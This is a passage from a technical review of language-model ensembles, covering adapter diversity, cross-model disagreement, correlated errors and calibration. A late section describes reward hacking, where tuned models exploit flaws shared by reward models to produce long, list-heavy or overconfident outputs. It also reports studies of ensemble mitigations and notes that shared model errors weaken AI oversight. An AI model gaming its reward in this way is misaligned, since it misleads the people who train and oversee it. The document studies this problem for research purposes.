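Adapters on one base model have all of their pretraining in common. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured what shared training does to spread, the gain in log loss from pooling. They trained small models that predict text one byte at a time, up to 200 bytes of text per parameter. At a chosen point they copied the partly trained model and continued each copy on the same remaining data in a different order, updating all weights. Their reference was a set of models with separate random starts and separate data orders. If training branches after $b$ of $T$ bytes per parameter, the share of the reference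 spread that disappears is approximately

$$1-R=0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

where $R$ is the share that remains. The first four rows below are the branching points they tested, with values from the fitted law, and the last two are its predictions for other points.

| Share of training in common | Spread lost | Spread kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% | 92% |
| 2.5% | 17% | 83% |
| 12.5% | 34% | 66% |
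| 62.5% | 70% | 30% |
| 50% | 63% | 37% |
| 90% | 82% | 18% |

Members that share even the first eighth of training lose a third of their spread. The law cannot hold all the way to the end of training, because it would leave 14% of the spread to members that share all of their training and so cannot diverge.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues then replaced the full continuations with pairs of LoRA adapters, trained from the checkpoint at 62.5%. The adapters had a quarter to half the spread of the full continuations from that checkpoint. If the full continuations kept the fitted 30% of the spread of independent models, the adapters kept roughly 8% to 15%. If pooling independent models lowered log loss by 0.10, pooling these adapters would lower it by about 0.01. Even when the rank was raised to half the width of the matrix, the adapters had less than half the spread of the full continuations.

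They also tried to increase the spread among members with a training penalty on agreement. Spread rose at every model size, but the individual members became worse, and the two effects largely cancelled out. Ensembles for large models start from a finished base model, so their members share all of pretraining, and spread also falls slowly as models grow.

### Two meanings of a diverse ensemble

Mühlematter and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with a method called LoRA-Ensemble. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) summarises it as keeping much of the accuracy and calibration benefit of a full ensemble with a fraction of the compute. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues cite the 2026 version of the study for good diversity and calibration in classification, and point out that its baseline differed from theirs. Mühlematter and colleagues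 compared adapters with models fine-tuned from one shared backbone, which also share their pretraining, while Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared them with separately pretrained models. Adapters could match an ensemble of models fine-tuned from one backbone and still fall far short of an ensemble of separately pretrained models.

The difference in baselines does not explain everything. The full continuations in the branching experiment also started from one checkpoint, much like models fine-tuned from a shared backbone, and adapters had far less spread than those too. The tasks may account for the rest. In classification, the adapters learn a task that the base model could not do, and different runs can learn it differently, whereas in the branching experiment they only continued the same kind of text prediction. The shared-backbone comparison is the relevant one for someone tuning a single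 base model for a task. The comparison with independent models matters more for errors of knowledge, which every adapter inherits from pretraining.

### Task tuning and preference tuning

Nearly all of this evidence concerns adapters trained on labelled questions with log loss. Their overconfidence comes largely from overfitting, which regularization and random weights can restrain. Overconfidence from preference tuning has a different source, because the reward may favour confident answers, and training with a new seed does not change the reward. Results from one setting may not carry over to the other. Lin and colleagues list instruction tuning and RLHF as future work for their method.

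The Bayesian-LoRA experiments included two models that had already been through post-training and were tuned further on MATH. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, ECE on the written-out reasoning was 0.122 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.107 with temperature scaling and 0.058 with Bayesian-LoRA. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the corresponding figures were 0.090, 0.089 and 0.063. These results are useful to anyone adapting a chat model to a task with known answers, but they don't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because the adapters learned from worked solutions.

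Two other papers train ensembles of adapters by reinforcement learning, which is closer to how chat models get their final tuning. *POETS* (2026) puts several adapters on the last layer and gives every training sample a random weight for each adapter, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean 1. As a result, each adapter skips about 37% of the samples and counts some others two or more times. The adapters were less diverse without these weights, and more diverse when the rank was raised from 16 to 256. In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), adapters on one frozen model take turns generating answers, but every adapter then learns from all the answers, which probably makes them more alike. Both papers use the ensemble to search for better solutions rather than to improve calibration.

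A direct test would be to train several adapters on the same preference data with different seeds, then compare the ECE of their pooled predictions with that of a single adapter on questions outside the training data. Ensembles of reward models would not show whether pooling adapters helps, because they average the scores used in training and still produce a single tuned model.

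## Ensembles of models from different developers

Models from different developers are more likely than adapters on one base model to disagree about a fact that one of them has learned wrongly, because they have separate pretraining, instruction data and preference tuning. They can still share errors, because developers probably train on much of the same public text.

### Outputs that do not line up

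The pooling formulas require every member to spread its probability over the same list of answers. Multiple-choice questions meet this condition because each model can give probabilities for the letters A to D. Free text does not, partly because each developer has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If one model splits "Vistula" into "Vist" and "ula" and another splits it into "V", "ist" and "ula", averaging their next-token probabilities combines probabilities for different pieces of text.

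Many commercial interfaces also hide token probabilities (Jiang, 2026, *DISCOUQ*). *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) counts the tokens in a piece of reasoning at which two models' predictions diverge strongly. If the probabilities of the model that wrote the reasoning are hidden, the method compares two outside models from one family on the same text. The amount of disagreement varies by family, so each family needs its own threshold.

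Even when models' probabilities are available, they are hard to compare. *Uncertainty-Aware Answer Selection for Improved Reasoning in Multi-LLM Systems* (2025) normalises the log-likelihoods of answers across models and by length before choosing an answer. The models' unequal ability is a separate problem, because a linear pool gives the weakest model as much weight as the strongest.

### From samples to a shared distribution

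The usual solution works with text alone. One samples several answers from each model, puts all the answers together, groups those with the same meaning, and counts how often each model's answers fall into each group. Suppose three models answer "Which river flows through Kraków?" five times each:

| Model | Sampled answers | Share for Vistula | Share for Oder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Vistula" five times | 1.0 | 0 |
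| 2 | "Oder" five times | 0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | "The Vistula" three times, "Wisła" once, "Oder" once | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Linear pool | | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Different wordings of the same answer, such as "Vistula" and the Polish "Wisła", have to count as one. A smaller model can check whether two answers imply each other and group them only if they do. Grouping matters more here than with a single model, because models from different developers tend to phrase the same answer differently.

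The shares can also be used to measure disagreement. The entropy of a distribution, $H(p)=-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$, is zero when all the probability is on one answer and grows as the probability spreads out. In the example, the pool's entropy is 0.67 and the members' average entropy is 0.17. The difference of 0.51 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only when all members give the same distribution. *CUSP* (2026), a paper on groups of vision-language models, uses this identity. Like other measures of disagreement, the divergence does not detect errors that all the members share.

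### Adding cross-model disagreement to inconsistency

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, skip the grouping and score the similarity $s$ of every pair of answers instead. They turn each answer into a vector with a text-embedding model and take the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. One model, the reference, supplies the answer that the user will see. Let $r_1,\dots,r_n$ be its samples and $r_1^{(i)},\dots,r_n^{(i)}$ those of model $i$, out of $m$ models. Then

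$$U_{\text{within}}=1-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s(r_k,r_j)$$

$$U_{\text{total}}=1-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s\bigl(r_k,r_j^{(i)}\bigr)$$

$$U_{\text{cross}}=U_{\text{total}}-U_{\text{within}}$$

Within-model inconsistency is high when the reference model's answers contradict each other. Cross-model disagreement is high when its answers agree with each other more than with the other models' answers. Hamidieh and colleagues call the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty.

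The link to pooling is clearest when $s$ is 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise. Model 2 in the example always answers "Oder", so its inconsistency is 0. Its average similarity to the three models, itself included, is $(0+1+0.2)/3=0.4$, so its total uncertainty is 0.6. This equals one minus the linear pool's probability for "Oder". For any model that always gives the same answer, total uncertainty is one minus the pool's probability for that answer. With cosine similarity the two quantities can differ, because the vectors for two different rivers may still be quite similar.

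The experiments used five instruction-tuned models: Gemma 2 9B, Granite 3.0 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model served as the reference on ten tasks, with 100 prompts per task. Both methods used ten samples. One drew all ten from the reference model, and the other drew two from each of the five models. Llama 3 70B judged whether the reference model's first answer was correct. The table gives averages over the five reference models.

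| Task | Accuracy | AUROC, within-model | AUROC, cross-model | AUROC, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| NQ-open (search queries) | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| AmbigQA (partly ambiguous questions) | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several documents) | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
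| QASPER (questions on scientific papers) | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| WMT16 (German to English) | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| XSum (summaries) | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Cross-model disagreement alone ranks answers worse than inconsistency does on most tasks, but the sum of the two beats inconsistency on all ten. Two of the three largest gains, on CoQA and WMT16, are the least certain, because the models were right at least 91% of the time and each AUROC depends on three to nine wrong answers. The gain of 0.15 on HotpotQA is better supported, with roughly 30 to 40 wrong answers per model.

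Disagreement between models helps most when one model is consistently confident. Hamidieh and colleagues pooled the answers from all tasks and sorted them by inconsistency. In the least inconsistent third, wrong answers had clearly higher cross-model disagreement than right ones, and this also held for the most consistent 5%. The difference shrank as inconsistency rose. Some earlier methods consult a second model only when the first is moderately inconsistent, so they miss these confident errors.

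More samples from the reference model did not catch them either. On TriviaQA, going from 5 to 20 samples raised the average AUROC of inconsistency only from 0.74 to 0.77, while one sample from each of the five models gave 0.89. With ten samples each, the gain from the mixed ensemble was 0.12 in this second analysis, compared with 0.04 in the main results for the same task. The mixed ensemble helped in both analyses, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

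Comparing answers across models also depends more on the method for matching answers than measuring inconsistency alone does. When Hamidieh and colleagues replaced cosine similarity on TriviaQA with a model that judges whether one answer implies the other, average AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 for total uncertainty but stayed at 0.77 for inconsistency alone.

### Where disagreement says little

Cross-model disagreement separates right from wrong answers best when the models get the same questions right. Hamidieh and colleagues measured this by the overlap between the models' sets of correct answers, which had a correlation of 0.72 across tasks with the AUROC of disagreement. When a question has one right answer, models that get it right agree, and models that get it wrong tend to give different answers. If the models get different questions right, the others often answer wrongly when one is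 right, so disagreement is high for both right and wrong answers.

The sum gained only 0.02 on TruthfulQA and 0.03 on both GSM8K and QASPER. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to questions with several valid answers or many ways of phrasing one. That explanation suits TruthfulQA better than GSM8K, where each problem has one numerical answer. The models wrote out their reasoning on GSM8K, so two solutions that differ only in the final number probably have almost the same vector. Comparing the final numbers would be a fairer test.

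Better ranking brought only small gains in selective answering, where a system declines its most uncertain questions. Accuracy on all questions averaged 64.2% over the nine tasks other than XSum. Declining the most uncertain fifth raised it to 68.3% when questions were ranked by inconsistency and 69.0% when ranked by total uncertainty. Declining a tenth raised it to 66.4% and 66.5%, respectively. The gain is larger for a system that answers only a small share of questions, and the error rate averaged over all possible shares fell from 0.27 with inconsistency to 0.23 with total uncertainty.

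Hamidieh and colleagues also tested two commercial models, both since superseded, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Total uncertainty raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it raised AUROC from 0.53 to 0.58, which is only slightly better than chance.

### Collaborative Entropy

Where Hamidieh and colleagues score one model's answer, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CoE*, score the whole group of $K$ models. They group the sampled answers by two-way implication, as in the river example, and define

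$$U_{\text{CoE}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}H(p_i)+\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i\,D(p_i\,\|\,\bar p),\qquad \bar p=\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_ip_i$$

where $p_i$ is model $i$'s distribution over the groups, $w_i$ is its weight and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term is the members' average entropy. With equal weights, the second is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so the two add up to $H(\bar p)$. Collaborative Entropy with equal weights is therefore the entropy of the linear pool, which is 0.67 in the river example.

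Sun and colleagues tested it on 200 TriviaQA questions, first with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and then with Mistral 7B added.

| Measure | Llama and Qwen | Llama, Qwen and Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, average entropy of the members | 0.670 | 0.687 |
| AUROC, divergence from the pool | 0.661 | 0.716 |
| AUROC, Collaborative Entropy | 0.683 | 0.772 |
| Accuracy on all questions | 0.575 | 0.375 |
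| Accuracy on the 80% kept by average entropy | 0.625 | 0.394 |
| Accuracy on the 80% kept by Collaborative Entropy | 0.593 | 0.394 |

Collaborative Entropy's AUROC advantage of 0.013 with two models is too small to count, because Sun and colleagues list the members' average entropy twice, under two names, and its two AUROCs with three models differ by 0.014. The advantage with three models is larger, but it brings no gain in selective answering. Collaborative Entropy's AUROC rises from 0.683 with two models to 0.772 with three, but this does not show that a third model improves the score, because the answers being ranked also changed. Their accuracy fell to 37.5%, the same as Mistral's alone on these questions, although Llama alone scored 67.5%.

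On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, AUROC was 0.878 with three models and 0.811 with two copies of each. The models answered only 7.5% to 15% of these questions correctly, so there were few correct answers to rank.

Sun and colleagues also report a 39% gain in accuracy from a procedure meant to adjust the models' weights. The procedure first moves all of a model's probability to its most probable answer, then multiplies the model's weight by one minus its entropy. After the first step the entropy is zero for every model, so the weights never change and cannot be the source of the gain.

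### A trained judge of agreement

Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trains a separate model to estimate the chance that each answer is right. The members are Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B, and each writes out its reasoning and a final answer. A program then describes every answer by several kinds of features:

- its similarity to the other answers and the size of its group
- its length and wording
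- scores for the quality of its reasoning, which Mistral assigns
- the member's stated confidence and token probabilities
- the identity of the member and its accuracy on the training questions

The best version is a graph attention network. It treats each answer as a node, links similar answers, and learns how much each should influence the others. Kallem trained it on 800 questions from each of four benchmarks and tested it on another 200 from each.

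| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of three models | 52.2 |
| Five samples from Llama, most common answer | 54.6 |
| Best single model for each benchmark | 55.6 |
| Logistic regression on the features | 58.0 |
| Graph attention network | 60.3 |

Information about agreement was the most useful. Without the similarity and grouping features, the score of a version built on decision trees fell from 59.1% to 54.0%, below the best single model. Removing stated confidence, token probabilities and model identity lowered the score by 3.8 points.

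Calibration improved too. Among answers with a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, the best single model was right about 65% of the time and the network about 78%. The Brier score fell by roughly 10%. Kallem did not test a calibrator trained on the same labels with only one model's answers, so some of this gain may come from the labels rather than the ensemble.

The absolute numbers are suspect. The best single model scored only 41.8% on ARC-Challenge, where Yang and colleagues measured 74.6% for Mistral 7B. Perhaps the program often failed to find the final answer in the models' output. Kallem also reports drawing 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, which has 817 according to Jiang.

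### Better ranking without better calibration

None of these three studies reports ECE, and the first two measure only ranking. Jiang measured both AUROC and ECE on the same answers, using five copies of Qwen3.5-27B with different instructions, such as to argue against the obvious answer. These are averages over four benchmarks:

| Source of confidence | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes for the leading answer | 0.770 | 0.084 |
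| One minus the scaled entropy of the votes | 0.769 | 0.206 |
| A further call that reads all five answers | 0.791 | 0.098 |
| Logistic regression on distances between answers | 0.773 | 0.040 |
| Logistic regression on features of the disagreement | 0.802 | 0.036 |

The first two scores rank answers almost identically, but one has more than twice the ECE of the other. The regression on distances has half the ECE of the vote share and almost the same AUROC. Both regressions were fitted to labelled questions, which partly explains their low ECE.

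Jiang then replaced two of the five copies with Llama 3.1 8B. The members disagreed less often, on 49% of TruthfulQA questions instead of 54%, but the AUROC of the vote share rose from 0.80 to 0.88. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several steps to answer, it rose from 0.65 to 0.68. This suggests that disagreement between models from different developers carries more information than disagreement between copies of one model. Jiang gives no ECE for the mixed group.

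### Members of unequal ability

Majority voting did worse than the best single model in Kallem's experiment. This can happen when the other models are much less accurate. If one model is right on 90% of two-option questions and two others on 60%, their errors are independent, and each is always certain, a majority vote is right on about 79%.

| Method | Accuracy | Average confidence | Brier score |
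|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.100 |
| Majority vote, with its share as confidence | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.153 |
| Strong model's answer, with the share agreeing as confidence | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.153 |
| Strong model's answer, with that share recalibrated | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.087 |

The vote is almost perfectly calibrated on average, but it is 11 points less accurate than the overconfident strong model and has a worse Brier score. Keeping the strong model's answer preserves accuracy but makes the ensemble underconfident by 18 points, because the weak models often disagree with right answers. Their votes are still somewhat informative, since the strong model is right 95% of the time when both others agree with it and 80% when neither does. Recalibration replaces the vote shares with those figures. The recalibrated confidences are only slightly better than a constant confidence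 of 0.90, which has a Brier score of 0.090.

Weights can limit the damage if labelled questions show which members are better. In the example, weights that reflected each member's accuracy would let the strong model outvote the other two every time. Hamidieh and colleagues argue that equal weights suit only members with similar error rates, so they chose models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Accuracy on GSM8K still ranged from 35% for Mistral to 69% for Llama, and adding the other models' answers lowered Llama's AUROC from 0.73 to 0.63. Llama's AUROC also fell by 0.10 on NQ-open, where Mistral and Granite were more accurate than Llama, so weaker partners cannot fully explain the drops.

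Smaller models can still help check a larger one. In a further test on TriviaQA, Hamidieh and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B as the reference and models of 7 to 9 billion parameters as its partners. Total uncertainty ranked the reference model's answers better than inconsistency alone. The partners affected only the score, so they could not override a correct answer.

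## Do members tuned the same way make the same mistakes?

Weak members can make an ensemble worse than its best member. Equally good members also help little if they make the same mistakes, and preference tuning may make that more likely. Suppose five copies of one base model are tuned on the same preferences. If tuning makes every copy more confident in the same wrong answers, the linear pool is as overconfident as its members. If the copies become too confident in different wrong answers, pooling removes much of the overconfidence.

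Members can share a wrong answer without sharing high confidence in it, and the pool's confidence depends on both. In this invented example, three members all get a four-option question wrong:

| Members' answers | Each member's confidence | Pool's highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong option | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Same wrong option | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Three different wrong options | 0.95 | 0.33 |

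Most studies record only whether models chose the same wrong option, so their results don't show whether the models were confident in it or guessing. An ensemble that uses the share of votes as its confidence also loses this information. If its three members all choose the same wrong answer with low confidence, the ensemble still gives that answer 100%.

### How often models make the same error

Fortuna and Bertalanič's data also show that different models make correlated errors. The data are 2.51 million answers to 529 estimation questions from 15 instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The correlation between errors was 0.591 for answers from different models and 0.906 for answers from the same model. By the formula for effective members, thirty answers from different models are therefore worth 1.65 independent ones, and thirty from the same model are worth 1.10.

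Part of this shared error is that all 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover near one million. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed that trend, the models' average errors on each question still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69. Every model's average error was also positive, so combining all 15 did not reduce the overall bias, whereas independent biases would have shrunk almost fourfold. Wrong answer keys could produce the same pattern, but dropping the 5.5% of questions with suspect keys changed the shared error by only about 5%.

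A mixture of five models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams made of copies of each model. However, it was not reliably better than a team of copies of its best member, and none of the 4,928 mixtures tested significantly beat copies of the most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b. A mixture's error closely followed its members' average accuracy (correlation 0.98). It had almost no relation to how correlated the members' errors were (−0.10), because the models differed so much in ability.

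Agreement between members became a less reliable measure of confidence after they debated each other. Three rounds of debate between copies of the same model reduced the spread of their estimates by 93% but changed their shared error by less than 1%. When copies revised their answers without seeing the others', their estimates ended up further apart than they started.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice tests to study a broader sample of hundreds of models from two public leaderboards. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong, then used a regression to estimate how a pair's characteristics affect that rate.

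| | Hugging Face leaderboard | HELM leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement expected from random wrong answers | 0.127 | 0.333 |
| Average agreement | 0.423 | 0.600 |
| Added if both models have the same developer | 0.066 | 0.022 |
| Added if both have the same architecture | 0.076 | – |
| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate | 0.050 | 0.135 |

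On HELM, higher accuracy raised agreement far more than a shared developer did. The most accurate models, which are the ones people want in an ensemble, make the most similar errors. A few pairs are almost duplicates. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them. The random baseline overstates the overlap, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and even unrelated models would tend to choose them.

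Coming from different developers is therefore weak evidence that two models make different errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that, in a fact-checking experiment, a Gemma model and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models labelled 1,000 items and were equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Half of these mistakes were false labels of "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5% of items, so the judges shared a bias towards one answer as well as gaps in knowledge.

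None of these comparisons isolates the effect of tuning. The nearest evidence comes from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which compares pairs of base models with pairs of instruction-tuned ones. Its similarity measure adjusts for accuracy and uses the probabilities of all the options. Similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among the tuned pairs, and the paper suggests this is because developers fine-tune on similar instruction data. The base and tuned groups may differ in other ways, though, so comparing the same models before and after tuning would give stronger evidence.

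### When a vote loses to its best member

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, asked 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and they conclude that voting fails because the models fail together.

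Unequal ability probably explains much of the loss, since the vote gave the weakest model, with an accuracy of 57.7%, as much weight as the strongest. The vote was still ten points more accurate than the average member and beat 11 of the 15. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but if all 15 guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on about 98.7% ($1-0.75^{15}$). The 98.4% figure therefore doesn't support Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the group has the knowledge to answer the questions but voting cannot recover it.

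The models' answers clustered by ability rather than by developer. Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. This is partly because two models with accuracies of 87% and 90% must agree on at least 77% of questions. Some errors also came from the questions themselves, since several of the hardest refer to a document the models never received.

Medical questions gave a similar result. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested four ensembles of three models under three conditions. The ensembles were more accurate than the average of a 34-model panel, but on average less accurate than their own best members. The paper also defines synchronized failure as the share of questions on which all three members choose the same wrong option. A majority vote gives these wrong answers full confidence.

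### Excess confidence in common

Members can be overconfident by the same amount even when their errors differ. *Shrome at Touché* (2026) trained four copies of BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to judge whether sentences make causal claims. The copies differed only in their random seeds. Temperature scaling needed temperatures between 2.18 and 2.39 to calibrate them, so on a two-option question, each copy's 95% confidence should have been 77% to 79%. Averaging helps little when members this similar in overconfidence agree on the answer, although one fitted temperature could correct all four. These models had no preference tuning, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how RLHF affects it.

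Post-training does push models from different developers in the same direction. For *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), researchers asked models to draw random samples from given distributions. They measured the miss by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Tuned models missed by more than their base models in all three families tested, by 0.15 for Llama 3.1, 0.26 for Mistral and 0.34 for Qwen2.5. In OLMo 2, a model whose whole training pipeline is public, the distance grew at every stage:

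| Stage | Distance from the target distribution |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After SFT | 0.321 |
| After DPO | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.442 |

This distortion also affects an ensemble that uses vote shares as confidence, because vote shares depend on how the models sample. However, sampling from a given distribution is a different task from answering factual questions, and the experiment does not show whether the models become overconfident about the same facts.

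Evidence from stated confidence is also incomplete. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident mainly on certain tasks, including logical reasoning and spotting invented facts. On an easier task, they reported 80.5% confidence and were right 92.0% of the time, so their confidence varied too little with difficulty. If this is true of every member, all of them will be overconfident on the hard questions, where users most need a warning.

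*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) provides the closest direct measurement. It examined questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, that GPT-4.1 and Claude models both got wrong. When both gave the same wrong answer, average confidence was about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude, so pooling two such members would give the wrong option a probability of about 0.82. The comparison included only 12 questions, and the agreement was not statistically significant. On at least one question, all four models tested gave the same answer against the official key, so the key may be wrong.

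Resampling one model repeats its errors even more reliably. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) generated three more answers to each question. All three supported the original mistake for four of nine DeepSeek errors and two of eight Claude Sonnet errors, including a false account of where the ambulance originated. In *Learning LLM Preference over Intra-Dialogue Pairs* (2025), pooling 30 predictions from one prompt reduced ECE only from 0.22 to 0.17.

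Taking the more cautious of two estimates works better than using either alone, but it cannot remove a bias they share. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), models estimated a coding task's chance of success before and after the work. Using the lower estimate instead of the later one reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.32 for a GPT model and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude. Models were also overconfident when judging code written by another developer's model, so favouring their own work cannot fully explain the overconfidence.

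### Reward models that agree on flawed outputs

Preference tuning gives members another source of shared error, the reward model that scores their outputs during training. Tuning pushes the language model towards outputs that the reward model mistakenly scores highly, a problem known as reward hacking or overoptimization.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried to prevent this with five reward models. All five started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data, with different random seeds. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgement. Besides the plain mean, they tested the lowest of the five scores and a score that penalises disagreement:

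$$R=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R_i-\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Bigl(R_i-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}R_j\Bigr)^2$$

Here $R_i$ is the score from reward model $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. When the system generated many answers and kept the one with the best score, both cautious rules eliminated overoptimization. Taking the mean score did not eliminate it when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

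The rules depend entirely on disagreement. Take two bad answers, each scored by three reward models, with $\lambda=0.5$:

| Scores for a bad answer | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus disagreement penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 0.2, −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.08 |
| 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

All three reward models like the second answer, so every rule gives it a high score.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models tuned the same way often make the same mistakes. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, from different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out preference data, but their scores differed when one of them was used to pick the best of many candidate answers. Models that shared its pretraining seed scored the chosen answer higher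 than models with a different pretraining seed did, which means that they gave high scores to many of the same flawed answers. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on the best of 16 candidates more than half the time.

Ensembles did slightly better when their members were pretrained separately. On a summarisation task, Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to choose among candidate summaries and measured how often the chosen summary beat one from the untuned system. It won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared one pretraining run and 90% with an ensemble of separately pretrained members.

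Ensemble members shared some errors even when they were pretrained separately. Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models against each reward model and against the ensemble. With a reward for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length on one task, and a reward for factual accuracy produced short summaries with few numbers. All the reward models had learned from the same preferences and extrapolated from them in the same wrong way.

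This result applies to ensembles of tuned language models as well as to ensembles of reward models. If five policies (the language models being tuned) learn from one reward model, they all learn its errors, and different random seeds change only how each policy comes to learn them. Leng and colleagues found that reward models prefer answers stated with high confidence, even when the answers are bad. A reward model with this preference would train all five policies to sound certain. Giving each policy a separately pretrained reward model might make them differ on some questions, but separate reward models trained on the same preference data can still lead to the same habit, as happened with the list-writing policies.

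Later work supports the caution. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a bound under which averaging reward models brings the tuned model closer to the one the true reward would produce. Averaging can reduce only errors that differ between members. The review of the field in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes that different seeds or models do not guarantee different errors once training searches for errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average judgement of four models from different developers, including the model in training. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but training still collapsed late in the same way.

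Models tuned from the same starting point can still differ in useful ways if the training procedure makes them differ. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trained eight reward models from Llama 3 8B checkpoints, adding one at a time to reduce the ensemble's remaining calibration error. The ensemble was meant to match the share of people who prefer each answer. If 70% prefer answer A, a single reward model that always picks one answer has a squared error of at least 0.09, while a mixture in which 70% of the weight prefers A has none. The mixtures did better than any such single model could. However, they capture disagreement between people, and factual questions have no equivalent supply of differing opinions to train on.

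### Choosing members by what they add

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, show how correlation limits an ensemble that votes on true-or-false questions. Each member $j$ has a hidden score

$$Z_j=\sqrt{\rho}\,U+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_j$$

where $U$ is the same for all members on a question, $\xi_j$ belongs to one member, and both are standard normal. The member is wrong when $Z_j$ falls below a threshold $\tau=\Phi^{-1}(\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is its error rate and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With very many members, the individual terms average out, and the majority is wrong when $\sqrt{\rho}\,U<\tau$. This happens with probability

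$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\epsilon)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

Adding members cannot reduce the error below this floor. The same model shows when vote shares become overconfident. If true and false are equally likely and a share $v$ of the members votes for one answer, Bayes' rule gives the chance that this answer is right as

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-K}},\qquad K=\frac{2\sqrt{1-\rho}}{\rho}\,\Phi^{-1}(\epsilon)\,\Phi^{-1}(1-v)$$

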